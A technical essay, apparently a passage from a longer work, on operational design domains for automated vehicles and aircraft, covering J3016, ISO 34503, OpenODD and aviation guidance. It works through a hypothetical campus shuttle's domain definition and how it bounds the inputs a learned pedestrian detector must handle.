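# Operational design domains as a bound on the inputs a learned component must handle

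## Known inputs in software assurance and the idea of an operating domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. For a driverless vehicle, it typically specifies the roads, speeds, times of day and weather. The term comes from road-vehicle automation, and aviation regulators have since adopted it.

Engineers who build the evidence that ordinary software is safe to use start from a statement of the inputs it can receive. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. For one that finds pedestrians in camera images, nobody can write such a statement. One proposal is to define an operating domain, which restricts the conditions of use so that engineers can state the inputs, at least approximately.

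### What a known input space provides

Consider a controller that reads a temperature sensor and runs a cooling fan. Its requirements give a valid range of -40 to 125 degrees Celsius, in whole degrees. The fan stays off below 60, runs at half speed from 60 to 89, and runs at full speed from 90 upwards. The controller treats any reading outside the valid range as a sensor fault, switches the fan to full speed and raises an alarm.

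Testers can work directly from these requirements, which divide all possible readings into five classes: too low, fan off, half speed, full speed and too high. They check the controller's response to one reading from each class, say -60, 20, 75, 100 and 140. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges, for instance by writing "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", so testers add the readings on either side of each edge (-41 and -40, 59 and 60, 89 and 90, 125 and 126), for a total of thirteen tests. With only 166 valid readings, a team could also test every one.

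A few tests can suffice because every reading from 60 to 89 takes the same path through the code, which a reviewer can confirm by reading it. A pass at 75 therefore counts for 76 as well.

The range check is a line or two of code that compares each reading with -40 and 125 before any other code acts on it. Whatever happens to the sensor or the weather, the code behind the check receives only the 166 values that the team examined. A wrong reading that falls within the range will still pass. If a sensor sticks at 20 degrees while the equipment overheats, for example, the check will not detect the fault, so engineers have to handle that hazard separately, perhaps with a second sensor.

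Traditional safety assurance requires most of the safety knowledge to be available before a system goes into use, but the developers of an autonomous system may have only a partial description of the environment it will meet, or none (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*).

### Why a camera image has no valid range

An invented campus shuttle, used here as an example, carries passengers between university buildings at up to 20 km/h and brakes when a camera-based detector finds a pedestrian in its path. Each camera frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 6,220,800 whole numbers from 0 to 255.

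A range check on the pixel values is easy to write, but it excludes nothing because the camera's output format only permits values between 0 and 255. Random static, a frame from a mud-covered lens and a photograph of a kitchen all pass. Engineers can add cruder checks, such as rejecting frames that are almost entirely black, to detect a dead camera. These checks still accept a sharp, well-exposed picture of something the training data did not prepare the detector for.

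The main difficulty is that nobody can write down which frames are valid or what the right answer is for each. The number of possible frames has about 15 million digits, so nobody can enumerate them either, but an ordinary controller with several sensors can also have more input combinations than anyone could run. A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 30 metres" depends on the word "pedestrian", which has no definition in terms of pixel values. Engineers use training because they have no such definition to program.

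Sampling by class is also less informative for a trained network, for a related reason. Testers can sort images into classes that people find natural, such as adults in daylight or children in rain, and test some of each, but the network has no branch in its code for "adults in daylight" that a reviewer could inspect. A correct output on one such image is weaker evidence about the others than a pass at 75 degrees is about 76, since a different coat or a shadow across the legs may change the result. Testers also can't check the edges of a class as they would check 59 and 60, because no pair of neighbouring images marks the boundary between dusk and night.

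### The definition in J3016 and the levels of automation

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a document published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces it from the June 2018 edition. An ODD is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". A note gives examples:

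- environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions;
- the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

A rain limit, a fenced area on a map, a daylight-only rule and a requirement for a barrier between opposing lanes would all fit.

SAE International last revised J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, on 30 April 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a technically equivalent text with SAE that August. According to DIN's project entry of the same title, work on a successor began in August 2023, but the 2021 text remains current.

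That text sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the ODD matters most from level 3 upwards, where the system performs the whole driving task. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, iTeh Standards' preview of the ISO/SAE version, gives examples. A level 3 feature might drive in dense traffic on a freeway with fully controlled access. When the traffic clears, the car has left the feature's ODD, and a person who has stayed ready must take over. A level 4 feature might carry passengers within a marked-out city area. If it leaves its ODD, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The campus shuttle would be a level 4 system. At level 5 the restriction disappears, and Hodge and colleagues describe the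 ODD as coinciding with the real world.

A level 3 or 4 rating is therefore not very informative without the ODD. For example, a car that parks itself in one garage and a driverless taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4.

Regulators have written the term into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a feature of an automated driving system as an application designed for use within an ODD. According to the law firm Sidley, a United Nations global technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. A separate draft UN regulation on approving automated driving systems went to the contracting parties in July 2026. According to the notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object.

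An ODD defines the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work. A manufacturer can include "light rain" because its engineers intended the vehicle to work in it, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

### Restricting the domain to make the inputs known

The proposal is to use the ODD as a range check on operating conditions. Even if nobody can list the valid images, engineers can list the conditions under which the camera will take them and keep the vehicle out of all others. The strong form of the proposal holds that this makes the inputs known again, so the usual assurance methods apply.

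Hawkins's guidance for the automotive industry, *Defining the operating environment*, describes how developers define and use an operating domain in practice. They first state its limits, which may come from perception (a camera that performs poorly in low, bright sun) or from the vehicle itself (longer stopping distances on water or ice). They then have to show that the vehicle operates safely inside the limits, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence is insufficient, they restrict the domain further. They also use the limits to choose test environments and to check whether the data coverage is sufficient.

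A first attempt at defining the shuttle's operating domain might limit it to paved campus roads on a fixed map, speeds of at most 20 km/h, daylight, and no more than light rain, with no snow or fog. ISO 34503, an international standard, provides a fuller vocabulary for such definitions. Even these few limits mean that the shuttle's detector need not handle motorways, headlight glare at midnight or snowbanks.

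The European rules for automated valet parking cover a feature that operates only in parking areas, at no more than 30 km/h. This domain is small enough that the Commission could list the eight positions where a tester must place the smallest road user the feature claims to detect, including behind a curve, just past the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The list looks much like the edge values for the temperature controller.

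The operating domain is a list of situations, but the detector receives images. A child standing just past the top of the ramp can wear any clothes, hold any posture and stand in any light that the garage allows, and each variation produces a different frame. The approval authority may add conditions to the tests, but no finite set of tests can cover every frame. The weak point in the proposal's strong form is the inference from "we know the conditions" to "we know the inputs". That inference nearly holds for a temperature reading, where the condition is the number the component receives, but a single permitted condition can produce an unlimited number of images.

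The list of conditions can also be incomplete. Hawkins compares several published schemes for describing an ODD and finds substantial overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but notes that none would claim to guarantee completeness. If developers leave out a condition that matters, the assurance work may never cover it.

Restricting the domain also makes a system less useful, which limits how far the domain can be narrowed. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes level 3 systems on sale in Germany that until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that regularly switched off. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. S&P Global also blames high cost, liability and slow regulation,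 so the narrow domain is only part of the explanation.

### The domain, the training data and the region of correct output

Even a perfectly written and enforced ODD would leave a gap, because an input inside the ODD may be unlike the training data, and the component may mishandle an input even if it is both inside the ODD and similar to the training data. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic sign detector to distinguish the real world, the ODD within it, and the part of the ODD that the model covers, which only approximates the ODD.

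In their example, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it if only a few training images contain it. In that case the data are the cause. The model may also fail to learn a sign despite adequate data, because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score. The fault then lies in the model or in how the developers trained it.

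Hodge and colleagues count both European failures as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, but it is clearer to keep them apart. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data, whereas an out-of-model-scope input is one on which a particular model's output is wrong, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Training data can also reach beyond the ODD, for instance if developers add public images of city streets. An input can therefore be any combination of outside the ODD, OOD and out-of-model-scope, as these invented cases for the shuttle illustrate.

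| Inside the ODD? | Resembles the training data? | Output correct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A student on a crossing at noon |
| Yes | Yes | No | A person in a grey coat against a grey wall, missed although the training data hold many similar images |
| Yes | No | Yes | A person in a carnival costume, detected anyway |
| Yes | No | No | A person carrying a mattress, missed |
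| No | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian on the public street beyond the campus gate, detected |
| No | Yes | No | A pedestrian on the same street, half hidden by a parked car and missed |
| No | No | Yes | A dark figure against fresh snow, detected |
| No | No | No | A person in a white coat in a snowstorm, missed |

Keeping the shuttle inside its ODD deals with the last four rows, but not with the grey coat or the mattress. An OOD detector, a run-time check that rejects inputs unlike the training data, could in principle catch the mattress, but it would also stop the shuttle for the carnival costume. It would not catch the grey coat.

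The regions also differ in what engineers can check while the shuttle is driving. Instruments can measure many of the conditions in an ODD, such as position, speed and rain, and a program can estimate how far an image lies from the training data. But nothing on board can directly check whether the detector's output is correct, because that would take a second, reliable source of the right answer, which would make the detector largely unnecessary.

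### Distribution and distribution shift

"Resembles the training data" can be defined more exactly using a probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input, or loosely, how often each kind of input occurs. If *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", then *p(x)* describes how often different images occur, and *p(y|x)* gives the probability of each label for a given image. An image is in-distribution if the process that produced the training data could plausibly have produced it, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if that process would almost never have done so. The difference is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose the cutoff.

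Developers often assume that the training data, the test data and the data a learned component receives in service are independent samples from a single distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. For a learned component, it takes the place of the valid input range. If it holds, the error rate on test images is a fair estimate of the error rate in service.

Distribution shift is any change that makes the distribution in service differ from the one behind the training data. In a covariate shift, *p(x)* changes while *p(y|x)* stays the same. The example in Hodge and colleagues is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night: a pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but brightness and contrast have changed. They trace such shifts to several causes:

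- faults in the platform, such as a camera that starts to blur, or a module that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius;
- changes in the environment, such as more rain or fog than the designers anticipated;
- bias in how developers collected the data, since some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record.

A distribution shift can occur even when every condition is within the ODD and no single image looks strange. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and 1 in 500 in light rain, and that light rain accounted for 5% of encounters in the test data. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.002, or about 2 in 10,000. If light rain accounts for 30% of encounters in a wet autumn, the miss rate more than triples to about 7 in 10,000, even though the detector is unchanged and both the ODD and the training data included light rain.

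The temperature controller's code is correct for each valid reading, however often that reading occurs. But the evidence for a learned component is an average, which depends on how often each condition occurs. An ODD that lists only permitted values omits those frequencies. One list of ODD factors that Hawkins cites, by Koopman and Fratrik, does include the expected distributions of what the vehicle will meet, even for rare but permitted cases such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

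## Writing the domain down with ISO 34503

The first attempt at defining the shuttle's domain was a single sentence that allowed, among other things, paved roads and light rain. Two engineers could agree on that sentence and still disagree about whether the shuttle may run on a wet afternoon, because one may take light rain to mean drizzle and the other anything short of a downpour. The sentence also doesn't specify whether a paved road under ten centimetres of water still counts. ISO 34503 lists conditions for developers to decide on and gives rules for writing those decisions down.

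### Scope and origin

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Specification for operational design domain* (ISO, 2023), provides a taxonomy, or branching list, of attributes and sets requirements for the format of a domain definition. An attribute is a named condition, such as rain intensity or road type, with its permitted values. The standard mainly concerns automation levels 3 and 4. It does not cover how to test a vehicle against each attribute or how the vehicle should monitor the attributes as it drives.

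Much of the taxonomy comes from an earlier British specification, PAS 1883 (Khastgir, 2020, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*), which lists most of the same attributes and adds thresholds and worked examples. BSI, the British standards body, has since turned PAS 1883 into a free guide to applying ISO 34503, with more examples and more on the grammar of definitions (BSI, 2025, *Operational design domain*).

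A developer following the standard compares the place of use with what the system can handle, goes through the taxonomy, and writes a measurable statement for each relevant attribute. The developer then uses the resulting definition to choose test scenarios. The definition may grow or shrink as these steps are repeated.

### The ODD and the target operational domain

The ODD is a specification of a system. The target operational domain is the conditions that actually occur where the system will be used. ISO adds a third term, the current operational domain, for the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

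The shuttle's target operational domain is the campus over a whole year, including snow in January, lectures that end after dark and an open day with thousands of visitors. If the ODD excludes snow and darkness, the university needs another way to move people at those times. The ODD can also include conditions not found on campus, such as a 10% gradient that the shuttle can climb even if the steepest campus road rises by 4%.

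ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the target operational domain or the ODD is larger. The target operational domain is first described as often a superset of the ODD, but a few lines later the ODD of any system operating there is expected to be a superset of the target operational domain. The two statements seem to use "target operational domain" differently, first for a description of a place and then for a requirement that a buyer sets, such as a university putting "must run all year" in a tender. The description matters more for safety, because snow falls on the campus even if the tender doesn't mention it.

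Where the target operational domain is larger than the ODD, ISO calls for risk mitigation. It also accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs where the vehicle operates, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for a domain exit, when actual conditions stop satisfying the ODD.

### The taxonomy and the rules for using it

The taxonomy has three top-level classes.

| Class | What it covers | Sample attributes |
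|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed location | Geofenced areas, school zones, road type, gradient, lane width, signs, road surface, junctions, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and connectivity | Wind, rainfall, snowfall, fog, dust, illumination, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Density and type of other road users, the vehicle's own speed |

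ISO 34503 classifies a bridge that opens for boats as scenery because its location is fixed, even though its state changes. The standard treats all attributes as equally important, so its taxonomy doesn't help a team decide which ones matter most for a camera.

Each class branches into finer attributes, and the developer chooses how far down to go. Several rules govern what the resulting statements mean:

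- Every attribute needs an objective measurement, which the developer has to supply.
- Naming a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. A definition that permits "rainfall" permits a cloudburst, so a system that can only cope with rain below 2.5 mm/h needs a statement at that level of detail.
- Naming a zone includes everything inside it, unless the developer explicitly excludes something.
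- Attributes that depend on each other need a stated relationship, such as a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.
- Developers may add attributes, provided that the additions don't conflict with existing ones and the developers justify where they put them.

The format must be readable by people and must support inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. Khastgir's examples use two layouts, a checklist and a set of sentences such as "For rainfall, we allow [up to 10 mm/h]". The checklist is easier to fill in, but the sentences are better suited to expressing a dependency between conditions, as in "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]".

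One of these examples comes from a real trial, the Capri project's off-road shuttle in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, and its two layouts, a checklist and a set of sentences, don't match. The checklist excludes icy and flooded surfaces and permits standing water in "small depths only". The sentences permit standing water without a depth limit and don't mention ice or flooding. Whether the sentences allow the shuttle onto a flooded path depends on how the reader treats attributes that aren't mentioned.

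### Permissive and restrictive definitions

A permissive definition puts everything inside the ODD unless a statement excludes it, while a restrictive definition puts everything outside unless a statement includes it. ASAM, which writes standards for automotive development and testing tools, illustrates the difference with a blank definition in the concept paper for its OpenODD format. The blank definition allows every attribute in the taxonomy in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode. One listed attribute is a lane less than 2 metres wide, so the developer of a normal-sized car who left the permissive version blank would be claiming that the car can drive in a 1.5-metre lane.

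If a developer forgets an attribute in a permissive definition, they claim that the system works in conditions nobody tested. In a restrictive definition, the same omission makes the system unavailable in conditions it might have handled, which someone will probably notice and complain about. The restrictive mode is therefore the safer default. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which expresses ODDs in a configuration language, implements only that mode.

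A purely restrictive definition is hard to use, however. If the shuttle's team listed only speed, light and weather, the shuttle could not run, because its ODD would not include asphalt, junctions or delivery vans. If the only road users listed were pedestrians and cyclists, a student on a mobility scooter would put the shuttle outside its ODD.

In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain that either mode can apply to the whole definition or to a single attribute, so a team can make the whole definition restrictive and individual attributes permissive. The rules on broad attributes and zones in ISO 34503 have a similar effect, because once a developer names an attribute or zone, everything within it is allowed unless the developer excludes it. For example, a restrictive definition that includes "rainfall" without qualification also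 allows cloudbursts.

A restrictive definition also has no effect on the road unless something detects the forgotten condition. If nobody thought of flooding, nobody fitted a water sensor, so the shuttle drives into a flooded lane that its ODD excludes.

### The shuttle's domain in full

The definition below is restrictive, except that it includes the fixed features along the route. All the figures are illustrative.

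| Attribute | Permitted | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | The 2.4 km loop of asphalt campus road on the survey map | Position on the map |
| Speed | Up to 30 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Illumination | Daylight, above 2,000 lux | Light sensor on the roof |
| Rainfall | Up to 7.5 mm/h | One-minute average from a gauge beside the route |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Visibility sensor at the lowest point of the loop |
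| Road users | Pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs and on mobility scooters; cyclists; motor vehicles with a campus permit | Gate control and campus rules |
| Snow | None falling, none on the road, none heaped beside it | Weather station and a morning inspection |

A fixed route lets the team walk every metre and record each crossing, hedge and blind corner. The domain excludes the public street beyond the gate because the university controls neither its traffic nor its roadworks.

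The first attempt limited the speed to 20 km/h. The campus limit is 30 km/h, and a slower shuttle would tempt van drivers to overtake near crossings, so the team looked for the highest speed that its detector could support. Suppose the detector has to find pedestrians within 30 metres, the system takes one second to react, and the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², which is gentle enough for standing passengers. At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), the shuttle travels 8.3 metres while the system reacts and 8.33² / (2 × 3) = 11.6 metres while braking, about 20 metres in all. At 40 km/h the total is about 32 metres, which exceeds the detector's required range.

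The team trained the detector on daytime images only, so the definition needs a boundary for daytime. Khastgir places it at an ambient illuminance of 2,000 lux. A simpler clock rule, such as "sunrise to sunset", would include darker conditions, because the light drops to a few hundred lux by sunset, and earlier under heavy cloud.

The rain limit of 7.5 mm/h covers light and moderate rain, since heavy rain begins at 7.6 mm/h in the same specification. Capri's trial went up to 10 mm/h. A limit of 2.5 mm/h would take the shuttle out of service on many of the days when people most want a ride, and the team has recorded too few images in heavy rain to support a limit above 7.5 mm/h.

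The definition replaces the "no fog" of the first attempt with a visibility limit, a meteorological optical range of 150 metres. This range is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. With a range of 150 metres, the fraction left after 30 metres is 0.05^(30/150), or 55%, and a dark pedestrian seen at that distance against a bright background keeps about the same fraction of their clear-air contrast. With a range of 50 metres, only 17% would remain.

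The domain has to include pedestrians and cyclists because every campus has them, and if the definition excluded them, the shuttle would never stay inside its domain for long. Cyclists make detection harder because they can reach the shuttle's path from well to the side of the road. The shuttle takes about 3.8 seconds to stop from 30 km/h, and a cyclist at 20 km/h travels 21 metres in that time.

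Snow would change both the images and the braking. On packed snow that had turned to ice, the shuttle might brake at only 1 m/s², which would increase its stopping distance from 20 metres to 43. The row has three parts because the taxonomy lists falling snow, snow on the road and snowbanks at its edge in different places. A bare "no snow" would leave it unclear whether the shuttle may run on a sunny day between heaps of cleared snow tall enough to hide a child.

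### What a machine-readable format adds

To process a definition like this, a program needs each row in a fixed form. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats an ODD as a set of statements, each made of an attribute, a relation and a value, such as "speed < 60 km/h". A statement is true or false at a given time and place. Not every relation suits every attribute, since "road type > motorway" has no meaning. Read this way, the shuttle is inside its ODD when all of these hold at once:

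position on the loop; speed ≤ 30; illuminance > 2,000; rain ≤ 7.5; visibility ≥ 150; road users all of permitted types; snow = none

OpenODD is a common format for such statements. ASAM (2025) lists version 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, as current. Its data model can be written in YAML (a plain-text data format), in spreadsheets, or in the language ASAM already uses for test scenarios, and users can translate a definition from one of these into another. The format can also describe the target and current operational domains, so a program can compare them with the ODD.

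The concept paper likens an ODD to a database query that selects every permitted situation and rejects the rest. With such a query, the shuttle's team could run a year of campus weather records through it and count the hours of service the shuttle would lose. If they later raised the rain limit to 10 mm/h, they could use the query to list the test scenarios that now fall inside the ODD. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should refuse. Sorting thousands of scenarios into those groups by hand would be slow and error-prone.

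The format also forces developers to settle questions they could leave open in prose. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported from ASAM's 2026 technical seminar that Andreas Richter, an engineering program manager at Volkswagen, found the industry unclear on the difference between "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios". But a program will still evaluate a badly chosen limit, so a valid file can still contain the errors described below.

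### Terms that nobody can measure

"Light rain" in the first attempt has no single meaning. ISO gives a figure below 2.5 mm/h as an example, and Khastgir uses the same threshold but lets developers choose other bands. Heavy rain begins at 7.6 mm/h in Khastgir's bands, while a sample statement in the OpenODD concept paper sets it at more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain at 6 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm is therefore moderate by Khastgir's bands but heavy by the OpenODD statement.

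A rainfall limit also needs an averaging period. Suppose 45 mm/h of rain falls for ten minutes and the next fifty minutes are dry. The average over the hour is 7.5 mm/h, so the shuttle would have satisfied an hourly limit while driving through a downpour. Khastgir therefore requires developers to state the time and area over which they average, and the shuttle's definition uses a one-minute average from a gauge beside the route. Rain at the shuttle may still be heavier than at the gauge. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the scope of the newer guide, includes detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind over space and time.

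Experts make these mistakes too. Capri's "small depths" has no number. Another example in the 2020 specification permits curves with a "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]", literally a radius under 2 millimetres. The writer presumably meant a curvature of at most 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 metres. A human reader will guess the intention, but a program applying the limit literally would reject every road in the country.

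### Attributes that interact

Suppose a shower has just passed on an October afternoon. The rain gauge reads zero, the light is far above 2,000 lux, and visibility is several kilometres. These conditions satisfy every row of the shuttle's definition. But the sun is straight ahead, ten degrees above the horizon, and the wet asphalt reflects it into the camera, so a pedestrian on the crossing appears as a thin dark shape in white glare. The detector may fail here even if it works well on wet roads at noon and on dry roads in low sun.

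The definition treats each attribute separately, so it permits every combination of the permitted values. Seven rows make 21 pairs, which a team can discuss in a morning, but the combination of a wet road and a low sun would not come up because neither road wetness nor sun height has a row. The taxonomy in Khastgir lists "wet road" among the surface conditions, and its illumination attributes include the sun's elevation and its position relative to the vehicle. With those, the team could write a conditional exclusion: when the road is wet, we do not allow a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon ahead of the vehicle.

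The exclusion takes the shuttle out of service for part of some afternoons. Banning either wet roads or low sun outright would keep it out of service far longer, which is a practical reason to write conditional statements even though they make the definition harder to read.

### Conditions left out

The shuttle's definition does not mention standing water. If a blocked drain leaves 15 centimetres of water at the lowest point of the loop, conditions on the morning after a storm can still satisfy every row. The water hides the kerb and reflects the people beside it, and pedestrians step into the roadway to get round it. The flooded lane is arguably inside the ODD, because the definition names the loop as a zone and everything inside a zone counts unless excluded.

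Fallen leaves are missing too. They cover road markings, and wet ones reduce grip. If they halved the shuttle's braking deceleration to 1.5 m/s², stopping from 30 km/h would take about 31 metres, slightly more than the 30 metres at which the detector has to find a pedestrian.

A taxonomy is a good way to prevent this kind of mistake. Among road surface conditions, Khastgir's list includes flooded roadways, standing water and surface contamination such as leaves, oil, mud and rocks. A team that goes through the list line by line has to answer yes or no to each item, or give a limit. The list also draws on experience that a shuttle developer may lack, since its steering group included the Met Office, the mapping agency Ordnance Survey and an insurer. Capri's checklist has an entry for each of those surface conditions except contamination, so a team can miss an item even when it has the list.

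The list can also have gaps. The 2020 specification includes falling snow and snow on the road but not snowbanks, which ISO added in 2023 as an attribute of the road's edge. A team that worked through the whole list in 2021 would have had no prompt to consider a child behind a snowbank. Felske and colleagues found the road taxonomies inadequate for farm vehicles, whose work depends on soil, crop type and stage of growth, and they added a layer for the farming process to an existing road model.

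For this reason ASAM treats completeness as relative. A format can ensure that every attribute in a given taxonomy is either inside or outside the ODD, but no one can show that the taxonomy lists every attribute that matters. Choosing a restrictive default does not solve this, because it excludes only what the taxonomy lists. Suppose art students paint life-size figures on a wall beside the shuttle's route. The taxonomy has an attribute for buildings, and the definition includes those along the loop. But it has no attribute for what people paint on them, so no one filling in the checklist would be prompted to ask whether the detector can pick out a real person standing in front of the mural.

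## From the system's domain to the learned component's inputs

The shuttle's definition describes conditions for the whole vehicle, of which the pedestrian detector is only one part. Rain lengthens the distance the brakes need to stop the shuttle, and it degrades the detector's images. The detector therefore needs a component ODD, which is the part of the system's domain that a learned component must handle, stated in terms that apply to that component. Aircraft engineers already divide requirements among the parts of an aircraft, and some now divide the operating domain in the same way.

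### Allocation from aircraft to model

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues start from an operational domain, which specifies all foreseeable conditions in which the finished product should fulfil its missions. They define an ODD as the part of that domain that engineers allocate to one layer of the design. Each layer therefore has its own ODD, whereas in J3016 an ODD belongs to a driving automation system or one of its features.

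The layers run from the aircraft to a subsystem, then to a machine-learning constituent, and finally to a model. "Constituent" is the aviation term for a learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation on a draft standard, defines it as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. EUROCAE is the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment. In the shuttle, the constituent would be the code that rescales each camera frame, the network itself, and the code that turns the network's scores into boxes around people.

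Kaakai and colleagues group the parameters of a domain into three kinds. Environmental parameters include weather and, for optical sensors, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters include altitude and speed. System health parameters cover whether the component must still work after, say, a sensor has failed. The shuttle's definition has no system health parameters, so it does not specify whether the component must work with a scratched lens.

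Their worked example is a learned subsystem for take-off. An aircraft's flight envelope gives the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number, which is true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. The subsystem operates in the lowest part of the envelope, and its constituent must handle Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from -1,300 to 15,000 ft. The developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to 0 ft and above.

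Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lies about 11 feet below sea level, so a take-off there would fall inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's. Kaakai and colleagues require that the model never receive such an input. The constituent therefore has to compare the altitude with zero before the model runs and, when the check fails, hand the task to something else, perhaps conventional software. This is the same kind of check as the fan controller's, and it works because altitude is one of the model's inputs.

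The upper speed limit of Mach 0.4 may be too low, since heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in service. If they missed it, the constituent's real domain extends to about Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues therefore distinguish the domain as specified from the domain as operated.

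### Data in the wrong place

They also sort the data that a component may encounter into six categories, with points from the take-off example:

- **Nominal** data lie in the interior of the domain.
- **Edge cases** have exactly one parameter at its limit, such as Mach 0.1 at 0 ft for the model.
- **Corner cases** lie where limits meet, such as Mach 0 at 0 ft. Some are infeasible and count as outside the domain: no aircraft stands ready for take-off at 15,000 ft, because no airport has a runway there.
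- **Outliers** lie outside the domain.
- **Inliers** lie inside it only because of a processing error. A scaling mistake can turn 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, which looks like an ordinary take-off altitude.
- **Novelty** data lie inside the domain as stated, but one more parameter would have excluded them.

Whether an input is an edge case or nominal depends on the layer. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose altitude range extends down to -1,300 ft.

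Novelty is the most troublesome category because its inputs pass every stated check. In the example, the model responds to a take-off at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft as it should at Mach 0.225 and the same altitude. Both points lie inside the model's domain. Kaakai and colleagues attribute the error to air temperature, which the domain omits. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the model's two inputs don't indicate the temperature.

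The size of the error is hypothetical. The standard temperature at 14,000 ft is about -13 °C, and the air would have to reach about 190 °C for the same airspeed to fall from Mach 0.3 to Mach 0.225. On a day 30 °C warmer than standard, that airspeed is about Mach 0.284. A real model might still respond wrongly to a shift of that size, but the example doesn't show whether it would.

Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in operation may not detect novelty data. They reason that if it could, developers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. This assumes that the developers knew which feature was relevant. Aircraft carry temperature probes, for example, so a temperature reading may be available but not used by the monitor. The main remedy Kaakai and colleagues propose is a thorough search for parameters during development. Checking the output can also help, but only when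 the wrong response falls outside the permitted range.

The shuttle has already met this problem. In Kaakai's terms, the frames from the afternoon of low sun on wet asphalt are novelty data.

### The status of aviation guidance

No aviation standard yet requires engineers to do the allocation this way. Kaakai and colleagues developed their categories for a draft standard that SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 are writing together, to be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committees were aiming to publish in June 2026. According to *WG-114*, the working group's page on EUROCAE's website, the document is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, should follow in mid-2027.

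The first issue of the standard will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not continue learning in service. It will also go no higher than development assurance level C, which excludes the most critical functions. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposals. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, lists the main steps:

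- Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI came out in March 2024 and covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them.
- A proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025.
- A proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper appeared on 3 June 2026.

The proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that do not require a person to be present. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. Comments on the NPA closed in March, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses. A second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

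EASA expects evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. Stefani (2026) interprets the current guidelines as requiring an applicant to demonstrate that the constituent's ODD is complete. There is less agreement on how to write that ODD. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) proposes a procedure and applies it to a collision-avoidance system. The resulting component ODD is more detailed than those others had defined for the same use. Engineers working on the same function can therefore write quite different descriptions of what its learned component must handle.

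### When the domain is the input space

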